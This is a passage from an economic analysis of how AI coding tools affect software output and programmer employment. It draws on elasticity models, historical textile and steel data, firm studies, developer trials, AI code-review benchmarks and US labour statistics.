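The rule also assumes that labour is the only cost, which was far from true of yarn. A pound of yarn needed at least a pound of raw cotton, and the mill owner had to pay for the machines. The price therefore could not fall as far as the labour per pound did, which is one reason sales did not grow enough to replace the hand spinners' work.

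### When coding is only part of the cost

Suppose writing code makes up 30% of the cost of software, other work such as design and review makes up the rest, and everyone earns the same hourly wage. If AI halves the coding time, the cost of a program falls by 15%.

The table starts from 100 hours of work. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, a 15% fall in price makes customers buy about 28% more software. Total labour rises by about 8.5%, since each program needs 85% of the old hours and there are 1.28 times as many programs. Coding hours fall by about 36%, because each program needs only half as much coding as before and the extra programs make up for only part of that reduction.

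| | Coding hours | Other hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| After, with elasticity 1.5 | 19 | 89 | 108 |
| After, with elasticity 0.5 | 16 | 76 | 92 |

To keep coding hours at 30, a 15% price cut would have to double the amount of software customers buy, which would take an elasticity of more than 4. If AI did all the coding, the price would fall by 30%, and at an elasticity of 1.5 total labour would rise by about 20%, though none of that labour would be coding.

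So the trade as a whole can grow while people who mainly write code lose most of their work. What happens to them depends on whether they can do the other work, as compositors mostly could not when page design moved to the screen. The example also assumes that firms can find people to do 28% more designing and reviewing. Chen and Stratton found backlogs at code review, which makes that doubtful.

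### Cotton, steel and cars

The elasticity of demand changes as a product gets cheaper, although assuming a fixed value simplifies the arithmetic. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) follows three American industries for a century or more. In each, employment rose for decades as machines saved labour, then fell as they continued to save it. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. By the second half of the twentieth century, output per hour was still growing, but the mills were cutting jobs.

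Bessen's explanation is that customers gradually got enough cloth. He notes in *Automation and jobs*, a shorter article for general readers, that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were also using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so they did not buy much more when the price fell further.

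Bessen turned this into a model. Each buyer has many possible uses for cloth, some worth a lot to her and others very little, and she buys cloth for every use that is worth more than the price. If F(p) is the share of possible uses worth less than the price p, the share she buys for is 1 − F(p). The effect of a small price cut depends on how many uses are worth almost exactly p, which the density f(p) measures, compared with the number she already buys for:

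elasticity = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

When the price is high, a customer buys the product for very few uses, so a price cut can increase her purchases by a large proportion. Once the price is low, she already buys it for nearly every use, and further cuts add little.

The arithmetic is easiest if the values follow an exponential distribution, in which higher-value uses are rarer. The elasticity then equals the price divided by the average value of a use. Labour per unit and price both halve with each row of the table.

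| Price, as a multiple of the average value of a use | Elasticity | Share of possible uses that people buy for | Employment, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 78% | 53% |

Employment rises and then falls, although the machines improve at the same rate throughout. Bessen proves that the elasticity also drops from above 1 to below 1 if the values follow a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. For the real industries he used the lognormal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, and estimated these elasticities:

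| Industry | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, a 10% price cut raises sales by only about 0.2%. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) reports that the model accounts for more than 98% of the variation in consumption per person, with output per hour as the only explanatory variable. Combined with figures for population, imports and working hours, the model also reproduces the rise and fall of employment quite closely.

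The model has to account for foreign trade separately in the later years. Cotton and synthetic textile mills had about 350,000 production workers in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71% of that loss, and 80% of the loss in steel, to machines saving labour faster than demand grew. But for textiles after 1995 the share is only about a third. By then, the American clothing makers who had been the mills' customers were losing to foreign competitors.

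A close fit to a smooth trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything else that rose steadily over the same period, most obviously income, could also have raised demand. Bessen replies that real income per person in the United States rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold, so falling prices probably mattered more. This argument is persuasive for cotton but less so for cars, where output per hour grew only 1.4% a year.

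Bessen also tested the idea on computers. If people already have most of the manufactured goods they want, computers should reduce jobs in manufacturing and create them elsewhere. From 1984 to 2007, average levels of computer use were associated with job losses of about 3% a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1% a year in other industries. When he allowed for lasting differences between industries, the effect outside manufacturing also became negative, though manufacturing still did worse. This supports his claim about where demand is weaker, but not the claim that computers create jobs.

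Bessen counted only mill workers, which left out the families who had made cloth at home. Their work disappeared in the same decades that his cotton figures rise. In Britain too, handloom weavers were losing their livelihoods while the cotton cloth trade grew fast. Elastic demand can create jobs in an industry, but those jobs may not go to the people whose work machines took over.

### The Jevons effect

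People who expect AI to create work for programmers often appeal to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. According to Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Jevons observed in 1865 that Watt's more efficient steam engine got more work from each ton of coal. Steam power therefore became cheaper, people used more of it, and Britain burned more coal in total. The Jevons effect, or Jevons paradox, is this increase in the total use of something after people learn to use it more efficiently.

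Jevons's argument about coal can also be applied to labour. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested that cheaper code could increase demand for custom software so much that firms would need more engineers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes the same case for lawyers and accountants.

Many people use Jevons's name for any increase in output after a price cut, but a Jevons effect on labour would be a rise in programmers' total hours. Software output rises if the price elasticity of demand is anything above zero, while total hours rise only if it is above 1. Schieferdecker finds the paradox useful for thinking about software but says the productivity argument cannot settle whether demand will grow by more than costs fall.

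Greater energy efficiency does not usually increase total energy use. Economists measure the rebound, the share of an expected saving that people use up by consuming more. Total use rises only if the rebound exceeds 100%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) puts the long-run rebound in road transport at about 32%. So when cars use 10% less fuel per mile, drivers save nearly 7% of their fuel and use the rest of the saving to drive further. Computing may be different. According to *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), rebounds there can be large because cheaper computation leads people to find new uses for it.

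### Does demand for software have a ceiling?

The strongest optimists say that demand for software has no limit. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, a 2026 essay, argues that programmers have never run out of useful software to write. Compilers, open-source code and cloud computing each made them more productive, but customers then wanted more software and the number of engineers did not fall. The essay concludes that AI could displace engineers only if demand had a limit, and that nobody believes it does.

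Jobs can disappear long before customers have everything they want. In the exponential example, employment peaks when people are buying for only 37% of their possible uses, then falls even though demand keeps growing. American cloth consumption kept growing after textile employment began to fall, but more slowly than output per worker. Programming jobs will grow only if demand for software grows faster than output per programmer.

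Direct estimates of the elasticity for software are lacking. The closest estimates are for cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, who used data from 2013 to estimate an elasticity of 1.2 for the early years of Amazon's service. Two later estimates are lower. One ranges from 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of rented machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. The other, by Brand and colleagues, is about 0.5.

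These figures are a poor guide to software, because a firm that writes a new program needs people as well as computers, and customers often take years to respond fully to a lower price. But they do suggest that we can't assume an elasticity above 1, even in computing.

Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) looks at software itself and is more encouraging. Between 2003 and 2025, American software output per developer rose by 150%, or about 4% a year, while total output grew by about 9.3% a year, so the industry needed more developers. Dividing output growth by productivity growth would give an elasticity of more than 2. Bessen expects a further 50% gain in productivity to increase jobs in the same way.

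But that calculation attributes all the growth to lower prices. Over the same years smartphones appeared, internet connections got faster, and whole industries moved online, so firms would have wanted more software even at the old price. If five of the nine percentage points would have come anyway, the elasticity would be only about 1. The data don't show how many points would have come anyway. Bessen warns that demand for software could one day be saturated, as it was for textiles.

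Some early evidence from the AI period is less favourable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a moderate increase in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may mostly take time away from the others. This is weak evidence about business software, which often runs without taking up anyone's attention. The new apps may also need more time to gain users.

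Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, accepts that cheaper code will lead to more software but denies that it will lead to more developers. He thinks companies lack good ideas rather than developers' time. He also expects much of the new software to come from people such as restaurant owners and teachers, who have never employed a developer and never will. The second argument is more serious, because the demand rule counts all the work that goes into software, whoever does it. If a teacher builds a program with an agent, output grows but programmers get no extra hours.

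The evidence that customers are building software instead of buying it is mixed so far. Malo and colleagues cite a global McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had given up at least one software purchase because it could build the function with AI agents. Yet purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell slightly. These national figures value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would miss most of the software a manager builds in an afternoon.

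The demand rule also relies on the assumption that people will still do the same share of the work on each additional program. Bessen acknowledged in 2018 that if a machine does a whole job, demand no longer affects employment for the people who used to do it. He thought this was rare, and found that automation had largely eliminated only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. AI may reduce employment without doing whole jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers also compete for the new jobs that growing firms create. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the demand rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 at 8.

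These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, and real firms might behave differently. Still, there is a general reason for the threshold to lie above 1. If AI does part of the extra work that cheaper software brings in, demand has to grow more to keep the same number of people employed.

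## How much more software do programmers produce with AI?

The labour AI saves per unit of software (k in the demand rule) depends heavily on what counts as a unit. Programmers who use AI tools write far more code and submit a good deal more for review, but finish only somewhat more software.

### From code to finished work

Chen and Stratton provide the broadest evidence from inside companies. They used records from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers track their engineering teams' work. The records cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, task lists, calendar meetings and AI tool use.

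Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI earlier with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose that the number of code changes at one firm rose by 35% in the months after it adopted an agent, and by 12% over the same months at firms without one. They would attribute the 23-point difference to the agent. This is valid only if code changes would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the agent. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because legal checks, security checks and trial runs delay some firms' purchases much longer than others', for reasons that have little to do with growth.

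They measured code by counting lines added, commits (saved changes) and pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review). They measured finished work by counting closed tickets, which are tasks that teams list in a program called Jira, and completed groups of tickets that make up a whole feature or project.

Demirer and colleagues tracked individuals instead of firms, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured finished work by releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use.

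| What increased | Assistants, Chen and Stratton | Agents, Chen and Stratton | Assistants and agents together, Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% | 30% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 5% | 23% | 150% |
| Finished work | No clear change | No clear change, at most 12% | 30% |

Of the assistants' effects in the first column, only the one on commits is statistically distinguishable from zero. Chen and Stratton's estimate of agents' effect on finished work is slightly positive, and their data rule out a gain above 12%.

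The two studies give very different figures for the amount of code, mostly because they measure different things. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter from one date, although many of its engineers may not use the tool for months. (*Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, their earlier article on assistants, used the date of the firm's first business licence.) Their figures therefore average users with non-users and understate the gain to a regular user. Demirer and colleagues may overstate the gain, since people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. They tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but they could not randomise who adopted. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. A seventeenfold rise in lines is mainly evidence that lines of code are a poor measure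 of output.

Tickets are also a rough measure, because one may ask for a spelling correction and another for a month's work. If engineers with agents took on bigger tickets, a simple count would miss the improvement. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each ticket, and found that the average predicted time did not change. The check would probably miss extra testing or tidier code that the ticket did not ask for.

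The March 2026 cut-off matters more, because by then the firms had used agents such as Claude Code for about a year at most, and the agents have improved a great deal since. Still, in both studies the gain in finished products is smaller than the gain in code, even though their data are very different.

### Why the gain shrinks

Chen and Stratton trace much of the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. In their model, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code programmers produce, and either effect can overload reviewers.

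In an invented example, a team submits 100 changes a week and 30 need a second review, so the reviewers do 130 reviews, which is all they have time for. With agents, the team submits 123 changes and 45% need a second review, which would take about 178 reviews in total. If the reviewers can still do only 130, about 90 changes get through, down from 100, even though the team is writing more code.

Real firms did better than that, perhaps because reviewers spent more time or looked less closely.

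Demirer and colleagues treat software as a series of stages, each of which combines what the previous stage produced with more human effort. How far the gain travels depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At a value near zero the two go together like cars and drivers, and extra cars without drivers are useless. They estimate 0.25. If X is the code that reaches a stage, H is the human effort there, and both count equally, then

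output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both equal 1 before AI, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and increasing it without limit raises output only to 1.26, because H hasn't changed. An agent can partly avoid this limit by also taking over part of the later stage, and Demirer and colleagues think agents have begun to do so.

Review became harder, but it may not be the only thing that held back finished work. Jellyfish, which sells measurements of this kind and so has an interest in the problem, suggested other reasons in a post about an early version of the study. Teams may be waiting for decisions about what to build, or for other teams. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing and on cleaning up old code. Companies may also have used AI for low-risk jobs such as old bug reports, where even a large gain in speed brings customers little.

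### Did these firms cut jobs?

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, measured from LinkedIn profiles. Their estimate for engineers, based on the number active in Jellyfish's records, is much less precise, so they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

Headcount also changes slowly when hiring changes. Raymond and Dillon (2026, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*) studied 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub and, from January 2023, could buy its Copilot assistant. They used the dates of the firms' regular contract reviews, which the firms and GitHub had set before Copilot for businesses existed. Firms with earlier reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot earlier, whatever their hiring plans.

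At firms that adopted AI because of the timing, technical hiring fell by 29% within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Raymond and Dillon detected no job losses as a result, and technical headcount did not change. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter adds up over a year to less than 1% of an average workforce of 8,000, so a study with Chen and Stratton's margins of error could easily miss the drop.

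Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before Copilot arrived. If the same was true of the Jellyfish firms, growth unrelated to AI could be hiding a small loss of jobs. The next section discusses national employment figures, which include firms that neither study covers.

### Timing programmers at work

Experiments avoid the bias that arises when programmers choose whether to use AI, but they are usually small and soon out of date. In early trials summarised in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), programmers with AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster. Gains across all of a programmer's work looked much smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of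 new Python functions in the United States and raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Much of the AI's code probably replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

In the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. As Willison described it at the time, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers' own estimates of AI's effect were badly wrong.

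That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR calls its own figures unreliable and thinks that the true gain is probably larger. The trial left out many of the people and tasks with the most to gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other developers refused to take part at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once or did something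 else while an agent worked, which made it impossible to tell how long a single task had taken.

Technical workers report much bigger gains when asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed experienced developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust the survey answers. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

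Even an honest answer about speed overstates the gain in value, because people do more of whatever has become quicker. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The same work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still spends four hours on each and now produces eight pull requests. That day's work would once have taken twelve hours, which looks like a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. The gap widens as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes a fifth of its old time, and the gain is 67% measured on the old tasks, 200% on the new tasks and 124% in value. The engineer would never have attempted some of the new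 tasks without AI, because they were not worth doing by hand.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized business-software company gave its engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each completed. He and colleagues tracked 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use, and much of its code was new, so its results are closer to a best case than to the average.

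The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its old level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models or something else at the company may explain it, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1.

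The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain why the first developers METR studied, who worked on long-established projects, gained nothing.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster than output, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

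Reviewers could not keep up with the extra pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also looked less closely. They commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, and the number that a typical reviewer approved without commenting roughly doubled.

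Quality did not fall by the measures He and colleagues had. The company undid a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Neither measure would reveal faults that nobody had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years. The company got through the bottleneck partly by accepting less inspection, which may cause problems later.

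### How well does AI review code?

If AI can find the faults that human reviewers find, handing reviews over to it may do little harm. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before accepting the change, and the other half were found only afterwards. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

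The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. A model released five months earlier, in February 2026, caught 47.7%. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. But people caught half only because the test contains equal numbers of bugs that people caught and bugs that they missed, and it cannot include bugs that nobody has ever found. The score also does not account for false alarms, and somebody has to read the roughly six comments that Opus 5 made on each change.

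The agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private code collections at one company. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. At the company only 23% were, and finding the rest took knowledge of other parts of the program. Agents also missed more bugs in larger changes, which is a problem if AI tools make changes larger, as they did at the company that doubled its output. Agents were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

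Other tests look worse for AI. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found only about a third of the known bugs in 174 changes. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful in some way. The tests seem to disagree mostly because they used different models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small model, found 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4% of those that human reviewers had missed in Yang and colleagues' test. Opus 5 found nearly twice as many in the latter. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, but this kind of test gives no credit for finding real faults that the humans missed.

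AI reviews can also find bugs without saving reviewers time. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and finished no sooner. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many of the AI's comments, yet changes took longer on average to close. Both studies probably used weaker models than Opus 5. Pereira and colleagues advise firms to let agents help human reviewers but not decide what to accept.

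### Are reviewers the new weavers?

Code reviewers are now in roughly the same position as handloom weavers in the 1790s. Cheap yarn had made weavers scarce and well paid, which gave manufacturers a reason to mechanise weaving. There are some signs that firms value reviewers more. Raymond and Dillon found that after firms adopted Copilot, the people they hired into experienced software engineering jobs had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to hold a higher degree. This is evidence about whom firms want to hire, but it doesn't show whether they pay them more.

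Spinners and weavers were mostly separate people, whereas the same programmer writes and reviews code. Firms could clear the review backlog by moving hours from writing to reviewing, but they seem to have moved few so far. In their earlier article, based on 17 million tickets, Chen and Stratton found that coding-heavy tasks rose from 54% to 55% of an engineer's work after a firm adopted an assistant. Agents may have changed this since.

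Reviewers are also likely to have a shorter boom than the weavers did. Power looms came into wide use decades after spinning machines, but AI that could replace reviewers arrived at almost the same time as the AI that made them scarce. Newcomers are less likely to crowd into reviewing than into weaving, though, because learning to judge a large program takes years.

An AI reviewer doesn't have to match the best human to be worth using, and neither did Horrocks's loom, which was slower than a good weaver. At $3 a review, it already costs far less than an engineer's time. Firms have more reason to hesitate than mill owners did, because a bug may stay hidden until it loses a customer's data, whereas a buyer can see a flaw in cloth. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too. At the company that doubled its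 output, some changes were already going through AI review and automatic approval by spring 2026.

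## Are there fewer programming jobs?

Chen and Stratton could not detect job losses at firms that adopted AI, and Raymond and Dillon found less hiring but no fall in headcount. National figures for the United States look similar. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher. But the number of jobs has grown more slowly since 2022, and most of the slowdown has fallen on young people trying to start a career.

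### Two official counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software developers and computer programmers as separate occupations. The counts and mean pay in this table come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 1,687,890 | 92,230 |
| Mean pay | $148,100 | $105,170 |
| Median pay | $135,980 | $100,390 |
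| Official projection | 10% more jobs by 2035 | 6% fewer jobs by 2034 |

The medians and the projection for developers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a careers guide updated in August 2026. The projection for programmers is a year older and comes from the bureau's *Computer Programmers*.

In the Bureau's definitions, a developer finds out what users need and designs the program, and a programmer turns the design into code and tests it. The Bureau's "programmer" is therefore close to the compositor. In practice the duties overlap. When a firm gives a coder some design work and a new title, the count of programmers falls and the count of developers rises, although nobody has lost a job.

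A table from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives 367,880 programmers nationally in 2009, four times the number in 2025. The Bureau has since changed its categories and estimation method, so the size of the fall is approximate. The decline began long before AI could write code. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as speeding up a trend more than two decades old. Programmers are also only about one in twenty of the people in the two occupations, so the fall in their numbers alone is poor evidence that AI is wiping out the trade.

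The official counts also lag behind the technology. The Bureau's estimate of employment in May 2025 combines six rounds of surveys, the earliest from November 2022. Coding agents had only just come out by May 2025, so the estimate reflects almost none of their effect.

Slower pay growth is a faint sign of weaker demand for programming work. Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 3.0% for all American workers, 2.0% for developers and testers together, and 1.7% for programmers. One year's change in a median is a noisy measure. It may also overstate pay growth in these jobs, because the median rises when firms hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

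*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, avoided the problem of job titles by grouping all the occupations that involve a lot of coding. These employ about 3.7% of American workers, according to The Decoder. Using a monthly household survey, Crane and Soto found that the number of coders was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor put annual growth about three percentage points below what it would have been without AI.

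Crane and Soto tested whether coders simply worked in industries that were slowing down anyway, and concluded that something had hurt the occupation itself at about the time ChatGPT appeared. AI is the obvious candidate, but firms of every kind had also hired a great many programmers during the pandemic, and cutting back afterwards would look similar.

The Bureau has become less optimistic too. Its previous projection, reproduced in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was that developers' jobs would grow by 16% between 2024 and 2034, to 1.96 million. Its new projection is 1.89 million jobs in 2035. The projected growth is still well above the 3% projected for all occupations, and the Bureau expects the demand to come from AI products, robotics, connected devices and computer security.

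### Vacancies

Several striking figures about software jobs were circulating in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) took them from the American broadcaster CNBC, which had taken them from two other sources.

According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, American listings for software developers had risen by almost 15% since late February 2025, while listings in general had fallen by 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. This implies that they were some 37% below it in early 2025 and had since recovered about a quarter of that drop.

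Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some jobs are in both groups. An economist at Indeed said that businesses still need developers to supervise automated coding and to help clients adopt new tools, which is work for people with experience.

Job listings are weaker evidence than hires, and AI may have made them weaker still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study is described below, cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to advertise more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

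The article's other headline figure, which CNBC took from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, is a fall of nearly 20% in employment among developers aged 22 to 25. The same passage gives a 16% fall for young workers across all fields exposed to AI. That matches the main estimate in an earlier version of the payroll study, so the AI Index probably used the same records. If so, the two Stanford publications count as one piece of evidence.

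British employers sound more confident than the American job listings would suggest. The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) reports on a survey of firms' plans for the next two years by CodeYourFuture, a charity that trains people for technology jobs. It found that 48% planned to employ more developers, 38% to keep the same number and 4% to make cuts, while 7% had frozen hiring. Nearly two-thirds expected a wave of "AI regret", in which firms have to rehire engineers. CodeYourFuture has an interest in the result, and firms may not follow their plans, but the small share planning cuts is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand.

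Evidence on actual hiring in Britain is less encouraging. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both countries, beginning in 2022. The timing casts slight doubt on AI as the only cause, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

### The payroll study

ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records from firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The records include each worker's age, job title and base pay.

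The researchers measured exposure to AI using ratings by the AI model GPT-4 of how far a language model could help with the tasks in each occupation. They then sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure. The least exposed group includes housekeepers and construction labourers, and the most exposed includes software developers.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

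Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that jobs fell by 19%. It covers customer service and clerical work as well as programming.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

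The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Changes in base pay also differed little between groups. Young software developers were a partial exception, since their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT appeared. Firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those remaining.

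Two further comparisons suggest that AI is a cause. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of the youngest workers was lower in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ) in how often they did so. There was no such fall in occupations where people worked with the model. In the second comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But people in the heavy-use states are also more likely to work in technology, so this comparison could reflect a slump in the technology industry.

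### What else could explain the gap?

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and it makes jobs easier to send abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike on the factor being tested. The table gives the shortfall for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018.

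| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| How sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How many of its job advertisements offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| How many of its workers have degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Higher interest rates are a poor explanation for the gap. Occupations highly exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to interest rates, because higher rates hurt trades such as construction most, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms that relied on borrowed or invested money.

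Allowing for education makes a bigger difference, halving the gap. But this is hard to interpret, because AI may be best at the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at university. If so, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic instead left graduates with poorer skills, the smaller gap is the better estimate.

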